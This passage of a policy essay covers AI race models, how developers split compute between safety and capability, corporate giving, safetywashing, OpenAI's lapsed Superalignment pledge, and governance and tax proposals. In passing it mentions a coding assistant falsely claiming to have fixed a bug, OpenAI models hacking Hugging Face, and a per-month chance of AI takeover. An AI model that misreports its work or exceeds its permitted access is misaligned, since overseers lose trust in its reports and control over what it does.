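Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, even its own, which Armstrong and colleagues thought was close to the truth in 2013. A team that trims its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by 1 ÷ *μ* for each unit it trims, and beating a successful rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss:

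*s* × *e* ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*

Each team therefore chooses *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), or total safety if the result is 1 or more. The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1, calculated from this formula and similar ones for better-informed teams. At that value, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all its precautions.

| | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Each team knows everyone's capability |
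|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More rivals and more enmity both raise the risk here. When capability matters more, teams gain less by skimping on safety, and doubling *μ* reduces the 50% in the second row to zero.

The surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' progress. A team that learns it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has reason to hurry. By that logic, Anthropic's published measurements of its own progress could spur on a competitor that had thought it was further behind. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and so harder to agree to slow down.

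The model assumes one winner and one decisive moment, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and sell them side by side. It also assumes that every precaution slows development. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that a race to the bottom can happen even if safety spending speeds development, as long as other spending would speed it more. This seems true of most safety research, including honesty training that also improves a product.

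### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a choice closer to a real budget. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed.

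Once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

The most relevant result for a developer with money to spare is that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are few enough competitors, it also makes AGI safer, because firms have enough for both speed and safety, but with too many it makes AGI more dangerous. So if Anthropic and its rivals all raise tens of billions of dollars from investors and keep the money in the business, the world may be less safe even though every safety budget grows.

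Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends his model of a single company dividing its compute to three rival developers, each choosing how much to put into capability research. One of them will win a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a developer's odds, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys the value of all of them. A developer that slows down alone lowers its chance of winning and reduces only its own part of the danger. With Gan's numbers, a developer deciding alone will accept a month's delay only if it removes 33 times as much hazard as the three would require if they set a pace together.

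Gan then forces all three to spend more on safety and lets them choose their research shares again.

| Safety's share of compute | Capability research's share, when racing | Chance of catastrophe, when racing | Chance of catastrophe, with a jointly chosen pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A fivefold increase in safety compute improves safety a good deal, but developers respond to the added safety by moving faster. In a variant where safety research becomes more productive, this speedup cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement.

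If one of the three developers nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

These figures describe an invented industry. Gan set the strength of the contest to make racing developers put half their compute into research, so the model can't show that real developers race this hard. He also assumes the safety share. Serving customers earns nothing in this version, so a developer free to choose would move its customers' chips to safety. The model is therefore better at explaining why developers hurry than why they put little compute into safety.

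*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also wait and let a rival run the risky experiment of deploying first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when profit-seeking firms can slow down together without a government, by watching and responding to each other's progress. Developers use their newest systems internally first, so rivals see them only after a lag, which presumably makes it easier to cheat.

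#### Evidence from people

There is little direct evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired people off and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. It tested whether players responded mainly to the level of risk, their own willingness to take risks, or their position in the race. As the title says, falling behind drove the unsafe choices.

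In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average and the leader takes a prize, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses everything it has earned. Only the company that makes the unsafe choices bears that risk. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, so a real developer has less selfish reason to hold back than these players did. Unlike the players, real developers also have lawyers, regulators and reputations.

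The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report finds limited evidence on how well these work over the long term. One informed opinion, from an anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, is that firms will release models even when they privately think serious harm is probable. The expert says car and chemical companies have acted the same way.

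### Why racing doesn't stop the gifts

Competition puts much less pressure on philanthropy than on safety research, because a month of extra testing can delay the next model and giving away shares doesn't. A developer under competitive pressure can therefore give generously while rushing its testing, so its donations are weak evidence of how careful it is.

Giving might slow the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on Armstrong and colleagues' model to study a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner must give half its prize to a cause that every team values as much as its own profit. A losing team then gets half the value of winning, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%.

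If the losers do not care about the cause, the pledge has no effect in the model, because it shrinks the winner's prize without making defeat any less bad. The Anthropic founders' revocable pledge could make the race less intense only if people at OpenAI and Google valued the causes and trusted the founders to keep their word. The pledge would also not reduce the incentive to win for managers who race for status or influence.

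### Gifts that people can see

A developer can publicize a food bank it funded more easily than a disaster its researchers prevented. The public mostly sees safety work when it fails, or when a company delays a model and explains why. Evidence from other industries suggests that companies use the visibility of gifts for more than one purpose.

#### Giving as political influence

In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) looked for political motives in the giving of charitable foundations linked to large American corporations. When a district's representative joined a congressional committee that mattered to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that district. Companies' open political donations followed much the same pattern. Bertrand and colleagues also found that a nonprofit with a member of Congress on its board was four times more likely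 to receive grants than similar nonprofits.

An estimated 6.3% of corporate giving may be politically motivated, 2.5 times as much as companies give through political action committees, the usual legal channel for campaign donations. Ho (2020) converts this to $1.13 billion of the $18 billion that American firms gave in 2014, and calls 6.3% the most conservative estimate.

This result probably applies to Anthropic's corporate giving, since governments are deciding how to regulate AI and the company's managers will control its fund. The fund's ban on lobbying and political donations would not prevent what Bertrand and colleagues found, because the money in their study went to ordinary charities. The result applies less clearly to the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company instead of answering to it, although its wealth depends on the company's success.

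Even so, the estimate leaves about 94% of corporate giving unexplained by politics, and a donation to a food bank feeds people even if the motive is political. Such giving does less good when donors choose recipients for their political connections. A clinic in Malawi has no member of Congress, so a donor seeking political influence has one more reason to give at home. Most of the AI developers' traceable giving stays in rich countries, but donors who prefer to help people nearby would produce the same pattern.

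#### Doing good after doing harm

In *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, Kotchen and Moon (2012) asked whether companies do good to make up for harm. They followed nearly 3,000 listed companies over 15 years and found that companies which did more harm also did more good. The link was stronger in industries under public scrutiny.

Kotchen and Moon found that companies with a poor record on the environment, human rights or community relations tended to do more good in the same area. But companies facing concerns about their corporate governance seemed to do good in other areas instead of reforming how they were run.

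The evidence for cause and effect is weaker than for political giving. Kotchen and Moon called the relationship causal in their 2011 working paper but dropped the word from the published abstract. Unless the analysis fully allows for company size, the relationship may also arise because large companies attract more criticism and run more charitable programmes. The data came from KLD, a firm that rates companies' social records. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* found that the environmental strengths KLD listed did not accurately predict pollution or breaches of the rules, so some of the good conduct recorded in the data may have been only publicity.

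The governance finding is the most relevant to AI developers because much of the criticism of them is about who controls them. The OpenAI Foundation announced a large round of community grants two months after OpenAI's disputed reorganisation. The timing fits the theory, but the Foundation had also just received the wealth that made such large grants possible, so this case is weak evidence.

#### Moral licensing

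Charity could also make a company's own staff behave worse. In a field experiment by the economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni, a firm's charitable giving increased misconduct among its workers. Psychologists call this moral licensing, where people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something worse.

An engineer at an AI developer might similarly skip a tedious safety check because the company is already saving lives elsewhere. Many of Anthropic's employees can also take personal credit for the giving, through its donation-matching programme. But people who join a company partly because they worry about AI may see giving and careful testing as part of the same commitment. The experiment shows that licensing can happen in a workplace, so it is worth watching for, but it is poor evidence of how safety researchers behave.

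### When better scores look like better safety

A company can also improve its image by presenting its existing capability research or public relations as progress in safety, which is called safetywashing. A team can do this sincerely if it believes that a higher score on a safety test means a safer model.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely such scores follow a model's general ability. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation among the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean that the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

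| Test | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally, for example in loan decisions | 33% |
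| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with general ability, so the first four safety tests tracked it at least as closely. A developer could raise its scores on those four tests by training a bigger model, and credit the gains to its safety spending.

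The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is correct 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues measured calibration with two formulas on the same set of questions. Scores from one formula had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, and scores from the other only 20.1%. A company that compared its models using the first formula could announce better calibration when its new model was only more accurate.

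A quality can be valuable even when the correlation is high. A medical assistant that makes fewer factual mistakes is safer for patients, whatever caused the improvement. But a high correlation undermines the claim that separate safety research produced the gain. A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, since a test that measured nothing useful could also have one.

The study's models, such as Llama-3 70B, are far weaker than those of 2026, so the percentages may have changed. The relabelling it describes is still a concern, and Dean and Larsen's strict rule for sorting projects guards against it in compute accounts. Events have also supported the point that models can become more capable without becoming safer. OpenAI's models, for example, were capable enough to hack Hugging Face.

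### The commercial case for safety

All this assumes that a developer gives something up by working on safety. But Anthropic's prospectus describes a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing", as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If that is right, competition should push developers to spend more on safety.

Customers supply part of the pressure. In the game in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers divide a market in proportion to their speed, but customers may find out that one of them has ignored safety and stop buying from it. Suppose a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast as its careful rival. It gets 60% of the market instead of the 50% it would get by being careful too. If the chance of discovery is more than one in six, its expected share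 falls below 50% and the carelessness doesn't pay. (This leaves out the cost of the precautions and any special prize for finishing first, both of which would make carelessness more tempting.)

Lawsuits and angry shareholders add to the pressure. The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise them. That maximum is about 25 times the rough estimate given earlier for a year of Anthropic's safety compute. A company that expects to make payments this large has a selfish reason to prevent harm.

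Safety may also help with hiring. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and built a company around their own view of AI safety, and all seven remain at Anthropic. A developer that abandoned safety could lose people like them, who are hard to replace. It is difficult to tell how much safety matters to the average recruit, since Anthropic also offers high pay and shares that have risen enormously in value.

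The company can point to some costly choices. It gave up sales for the sake of safety when it limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It also told investors that it had chosen not to build image and video generators so that it could direct compute "toward our research and safety priorities". That choice is harder to credit to safety, because the phrase covers research of every kind and the compute may mostly have gone to capability work.

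thezvi reads the prospectus less kindly, arguing that it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. A prospectus is a poor place to look for such willingness, because investors want to hear that doing right is also profitable. But the same document's long list of risk factors shows that the company was willing to tell them unwelcome things.

The commercial case for safety research is convincing for faults that customers notice, such as a coding assistant's false claim to have fixed a bug. But customers can't see whether a developer skipped a test for deception that would matter only in a much more powerful model. A developer would also face no lawsuits or lost customers after a catastrophe that killed everyone, and after a lesser disaster it could go bankrupt before paying for all the harm.

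Customers also turn away from less capable models. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi considered disappointing by the company's standards and blamed partly on its models becoming less useful in practice compared with rivals. If a few months of weaker models can slow growth that much, managers will notice revenue lost to delays long before they see the benefits of research into remote dangers.

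### Which pressure distorts the split more

The evidence on reputation is stronger than anything in the race models because it comes from real companies and covers many years. But it mostly explains which causes companies give to and when. None of the studies shows a company making its product less safe to pay for a gift. Even a gift of shares made for the worst motives would do little direct damage to safety research.

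Competition affects the chips and researchers themselves. In the theoretical models where competition is dangerous, a developer gets most of the reward for being early and bears only a small part of the harm if something goes badly wrong. This is hard to dispute, and it makes competition the more likely reason for a developer to spend less on safety than it would be willing to defend, especially on work that customers can't see. But the models rest on assumptions that nobody has tested in the industry, and Mythos Preview shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a commercial cost.

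If developers published safety's share of their compute every week, outsiders could check whether it fell after a rival released a better model. A large training run would also lower the share, so a single drop would mean little, but repeated drops after rivals' releases at several companies would be evidence of a race. If the share held steady through a series of such releases, the commercial case for safety would look much stronger.

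## Rules for setting the split, and who decides

A developer that expects its managers to cut safety research when a rival pulls ahead could bind them beforehand with a rule. A government could impose a rule on developers that won't adopt their own. Most proposed rules set a fixed percentage, and they differ mainly in whether it applies to compute, research spending, profit or the company's shares.

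### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. It disbanded the team ten months later.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all of them said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The sources were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, also said publicly after resigning that it had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

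The wording made a breach hard to prove. One source told Kahn that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On the last reading, nobody could have shown before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem rather than to one team, so it could have counted related work elsewhere in the company toward the 20%.

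The pledge covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's compute grows tenfold after such a pledge, it can keep the pledge while safety's share of its total compute falls by 90%.

Kahn's sources added that the team lost its only effective advocate when its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, stopped working at OpenAI after voting to fire Altman. A pledge isn't binding if the safety team needs a powerful executive to win its share again every quarter.

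### A third of research budgets

Safety spending set as a share of the research budget grows with the company. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

By the earlier estimates, a third of Anthropic's research compute in the first half of 2026 would have cost about $2 billion, more than five times what the company seems to have spent on safety compute.

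Bengio and colleagues don't derive the one-third figure. They call it comparable to spending on capabilities, although a company that spent exactly one third on safety would spend twice as much on everything else. They also estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety, which supports a large increase but not any particular number.

Their definition is broad, covering work on bias, risks to society and defences against AI-enabled attacks as well as alignment and interpretability. All of this may deserve money, but a company could get much closer to a third by counting projects it already runs.

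The proposal also includes no penalty, so a company that ignores it risks only criticism. Public funders may be easier to hold to the target because governments usually publish their grants.

### Minimum shares of compute

Under the compute rules in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the US government would require developers to use minimum shares of their compute for serving outside customers and for safety research. If those minimums were 70% and 25%, for example, at most 5% would remain for capability research. This would roughly reverse Anthropic's current split between serving users and everything else, since at most about a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to paying customers and free users.

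AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits make sense once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. It suggests trying a safety minimum of 5 to 20% until then.

A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the results and code from their safety compute, apart from exceptions that auditors approve. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, which would count as both safety spending and philanthropy.

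Publication could make the research less useful. A company won't want to run safety experiments on its newest code if it has to publish that code, so its researchers may end up studying outdated systems. Safety research would also advance capabilities somewhat. AI Futures Project's projections assume that the 25% of compute spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly. On that assumption, safety research would account for half of the remaining effort on capabilities.

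Constant shares also slow AI down at the wrong time, because most of the delay comes while models are still fairly weak. AI Futures Project would ideally replace them with a ceiling on risk, which independent assessors would estimate. Its example is a chance of about 1% per company per month that AI irreversibly takes over. Three companies that stayed at this ceiling for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42%. (For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.)

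A risk ceiling depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them for low risk estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. A compute share is cruder but harder to abuse, since it applies to every frontier developer and auditors can count chips.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a looser rule. If automated AI research passed a risk threshold, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the risky work to either expanding the use of AI or improving safety and resilience. A company could comply by serving more customers, without spending more on safety.

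### Shares of profit and shares of the company

Rules for giving differ in what they base the donation on. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise, while enormous profits are still unlikely, to donate part of any they make. The clause works like an income tax, but its brackets depend on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

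| Part of the company's profit, as a share of gross world product | Share of that part the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.4 trillion and 20% on the last $2.3 trillion. In total, it owes about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

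Such a promise costs little to make early on. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that if a company has a 1% chance of ever earning that much, the present value of all its expected payments is about $650 million. They note that this is about 60% more than the biggest corporate donor gave in 2015. That comparison makes the clause look more expensive than it is, because it sets all future payments against a single year of giving.

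The low expected cost also matters legally. American courts judge directors' decisions by what the directors could expect at the time, so O'Keefe and colleagues think shareholders would have little ground to object. A developer already worth $1 trillion would find this harder to argue. If the chance of a windfall were 30% instead of 1%, the expected cost of the same promise would be nearly $20 billion.

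A developer that spends all its revenue on chips could owe nothing under the Windfall Clause, however powerful it becomes, because it would have no profit to share. It wouldn't need the loopholes or clever accounting that O'Keefe and colleagues worry about. Any money would also arrive too late for safety research on the systems that earned it. The clause is better suited to repairing the damage those systems do, such as lost jobs, which is one of its stated purposes.

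Equity endowments, such as the OpenAI Foundation's stake and Anthropic's planned fund, gain value as soon as investors expect profits. But share prices are volatile, and the endowments have no duty to spend. Anthropic's board can also decline to add shares as the company grows.

### If revenue grows tenfold

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $40 billion, a compute bill of $20 billion, a research budget of $18 billion and a profit of $4 billion. The research budget includes the compute used for research, which is also counted in the compute bill. The developer's shares are worth $1 trillion. Three years later, its revenue, compute bill and research budget have all grown tenfold, its profit is $160 billion, and its shares are worth $5 trillion. Gross world product stays at $120 trillion, roughly its present level.

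| Rule | Goes to | Per year at the start | Per year after the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the compute secured at the start, spread over four years | Safety | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| A third of the research budget | Safety | $6 billion | $60 billion |
| At least 25% of compute | Safety | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Windfall Clause | Giving | Nothing | $0.4 billion |
| 5% equity endowment that spends 5% of its value a year | Giving | $2.5 billion | $12.5 billion |

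The first row assumes that the developer had secured a year's supply of compute when it made the pledge. Safety's guaranteed share of compute then falls from 5% to 0.5% without the developer breaking its pledge.

Under the Windfall Clause, the developer would owe only $400 million, which is 1% of the $40 billion by which its profit exceeds 0.1% of gross world product. It would not reach the 20% bracket until its profit passed $1.2 trillion, three times its revenue. If it spent another $40 billion on research, its profit would fall to the threshold and it would owe nothing under the clause, although about $13 billion of that spending would go to safety under the one-third rule.

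Two developers could both say they had bound themselves to fund safety and share their success, yet split their money very differently. One that adopted the one-third rule and the Windfall Clause would spend 150 times as much on safety as on giving. Another that combined a pledge like OpenAI's with the endowment would give away more than 12 times as much as it guaranteed to safety.

The largest figures are the least realistic. Safety researchers probably couldn't spend $60 billion a year well, at least not soon, and a company required to spend that much would have a strong reason to relabel other work as safety research.

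### Who controls OpenAI

Whoever adopts these rules can also drop them. At OpenAI, the Foundation alone can appoint and remove the company's directors, according to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this concession, among others, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also keeps the nonprofit in control.

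The company must also share the Foundation's mission and put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests. The most important term, according to Not For Private Gain, requires directors to consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions.

It is unclear whether this term protects the safety budget. Deciding whether to release a dangerous model is plainly a safety decision, but directors might treat dividing next quarter's chips between a safety team and a product team as ordinary business, and weigh profit as usual. The Superalignment team lost its compute through allocation decisions like these.

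The Foundation's independence from the company is also limited. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of its safety committee, must not sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to meet this requirement. The other directors can sit on both boards, in which case they would in effect oversee themselves.

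The Foundation's control of OpenAI can conflict with its equity in the company, although Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, presented the two as complementary because the Foundation's resources would grow with the company. If the directors blocked a model's release and OpenAI's value fell by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $8 billion on its end-of-2025 valuation, eight times what it planned to spend in a year. A director who cares about Alzheimer's research would have a charitable reason to allow the release.

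OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes in governance. It therefore already answers in part to elected officials, but neither state's terms specify how much it must spend on safety.

### Who controls Anthropic

The five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company, so they don't face the Foundation's conflict. The trust's special share carries votes but no right to profits. Under the original plan, described on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023, the trust would eventually elect three of Anthropic's five directors.

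By the time Anthropic went public, that majority was less secure. Boston 25 News reported in November 2026 that the trust now elects three of the seven directors and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that the trust can't make everyday decisions. If it dislikes how the company divides its compute, it can only try to replace directors, and it may not be able to replace most of them.

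The seven founders hold a special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a majority of them decides how to use it, according to The Straits Times. Four founders can therefore outvote every other shareholder on those matters. This protects safety research from investors who want higher profits, but the founders could still cut it.

The founders' extra votes begin to lapse only when two or fewer founders or successors remain in the group that holds the share. A founder can lose their place in that group by selling too many shares. If donated shares count towards that limit, a founder who quickly gave away the promised 80% of their equity could lose their say over the safety budget.

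### What Delaware makes them report

Section 366 of Delaware's corporation law requires public benefit corporations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to send their shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must cover how the company has promoted its stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and assesses the company against them. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

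That section does not require a company to report safety's share of compute or the total amount donated. A board could probably comply by reporting only the number of charities that use the company's product.

Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, so people endangered by a company's models have no such right unless they own shares. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million worth was about 24,000 shares, so a pension fund could easily bring a case. Even then, courts will usually accept an informed decision by directors who had no personal interest in it.

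Gadinis thinks the pressure on a listed company to be open could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's corporate structure, because many people will ask questions and the company will want investors' trust. That seems right for risks that could lower the share price within a few years, but investors have less reason to ask about research whose benefits go to other people.

### Whether companies should define their own mandate

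DeVaan argued that AI companies cannot regulate themselves or define their own altruistic mandate, and that the public has to do both. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she told the Associated Press. She doubted that any of the companies would willingly set aside enough for everyone AI affects. She also wanted governments to study the benefits and harms of AI themselves instead of leaving that to the companies.

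A bigger gift would address DeVaan's complaint about the amount but not her complaint about who decides. Even if Anthropic's board gave away half the company, the board would still be choosing whether the money went to displaced workers in Ohio or children in Malawi.

We let other donors, even very rich ones, choose their causes, but the people who choose an AI developer's charities also decide how much danger everyone else should bear and set the standards for judging their own record. DeVaan's objection is stronger against a developer's control of safety than against its control of giving, because too small a safety budget endangers people who had no vote on it, while a badly chosen donation wastes the donor's own money. The public could reasonably let Anthropic's founders choose their charities but not their own safety standards.

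### Taxes and public ownership

The simplest alternative is to tax the companies and let elected governments spend the money. An extra 10% tax on the profit in the tenfold example would raise $16 billion a year, 40 times as much as the Windfall Clause. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way, partly because taxes might fall short if a few companies captured most of the gains. Because of its brackets, the clause would do little to make up that shortfall until profits became enormous.

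Some developers support taxes in principle. Amodei has written that taxes on "relevant companies", or a higher tax on capital gains, could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

#### A tax on chips

A tax on profits raises nothing from a company that spends everything it earns. A tax on chips would raise money sooner, and Jones has raised the idea of using one to fund safety research. A 5% tax on Anthropic's whole compute bill in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $450 million, more than the company's estimated spending on safety compute.

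The tax would make capability research more expensive, but it would also make safety experiments and serving customers more expensive. Exempting safety work would bring back the problem of deciding what counts as safety. Gan also cites research showing that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk. Presumably the developer least worried about its models is also the most willing to pay the tax and continue.

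#### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on their stock and put the shares into a public fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Seven commissioners would vote the shares and could use them to block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

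The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call, although President Trump has also talked about giving the public a stake in AI companies.

At June 2026 valuations, the fund would hold about $7 trillion of stock. It could spend 5% of that each year, which is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per American. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. For the public's half to yield $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Anthropic has told investors not to expect any dividends for now, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

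Even the very profitable company in the tenfold example would fall short. The public's half would be worth $2.5 trillion, so the fund would need $125 billion a year. If the company paid out its entire profit, the fund would get only $80 billion.

The fund would pay for services like housing, education and health care. Its effect on AI safety would come mainly from the commissioners' votes. Sanders says the public needs to be able "to stand up and say no", a power that neither a tax nor a donation provides. But voters who received $1,000 a year from AI companies would have a reason to oppose a pause in development, much as the OpenAI Foundation has a financial reason to want OpenAI to sell its models.

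Critics quoted by The Center Square say the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive work abroad. The bill's rules against moving offshore may keep existing companies from escaping the tax, but they can't stop founders from starting new AI companies in other countries.

### Speed, expertise and political capture

Defenders of voluntary rules say that companies can act sooner than legislatures. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a Windfall Clause requires persuading individual firms, whereas a dramatic tax reform requires a political majority. But companies can also reverse course quickly. OpenAI was quick both to make its compute pledge and to disband the team behind it.

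Governments may also be faster than they look. AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already require companies to slow frontier development with little preparation, for example by making them use all their compute to serve customers. Bengio and colleagues want laws that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. Politicians could then agree on the rules before a crisis, and companies would face strict rules only if AI progressed quickly.

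Governments also know less about AI models than the people who build them. Bengio and colleagues doubt that regulators can quickly gain the expertise to test frontier models reliably. They would therefore make developers prove that the risks are acceptable, in a structured argument that government experts and outside auditors can check. The public would still set the limit on risk. This is a good answer for safety. Governments' lack of AI expertise is a weaker objection for philanthropy, since building language models doesn't teach anyone how to prevent malaria or retrain an accountant.

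Political capture is the hardest problem, because both companies and governments can do it. Sanders complains that AI companies can spend money to defeat politicians who oppose them, but a government can also misuse its power over a company. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic fought publicly with the Trump administration after refusing to give the American military unrestricted use of its AI. Refusing might have been much harder if a commission friendly to the president had held half of Anthropic's votes. A minimum compute share would give officials less of this power, because they could not easily apply the rule to one company and spare another.

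National taxes also leave out most of the people whom AI affects. The Windfall Clause would let companies send money across borders, which O'Keefe and colleagues consider a main advantage. Sanders's fund would pay Americans, and the American government seems unlikely to spend AI tax revenue on bed nets, since it has just cut foreign health aid. Most of the developers' traceable giving has stayed in rich countries too, but their founders can give elsewhere. A tax that replaced that giving could leave people in poor countries with less, unless Congress reserved part of the money for them.
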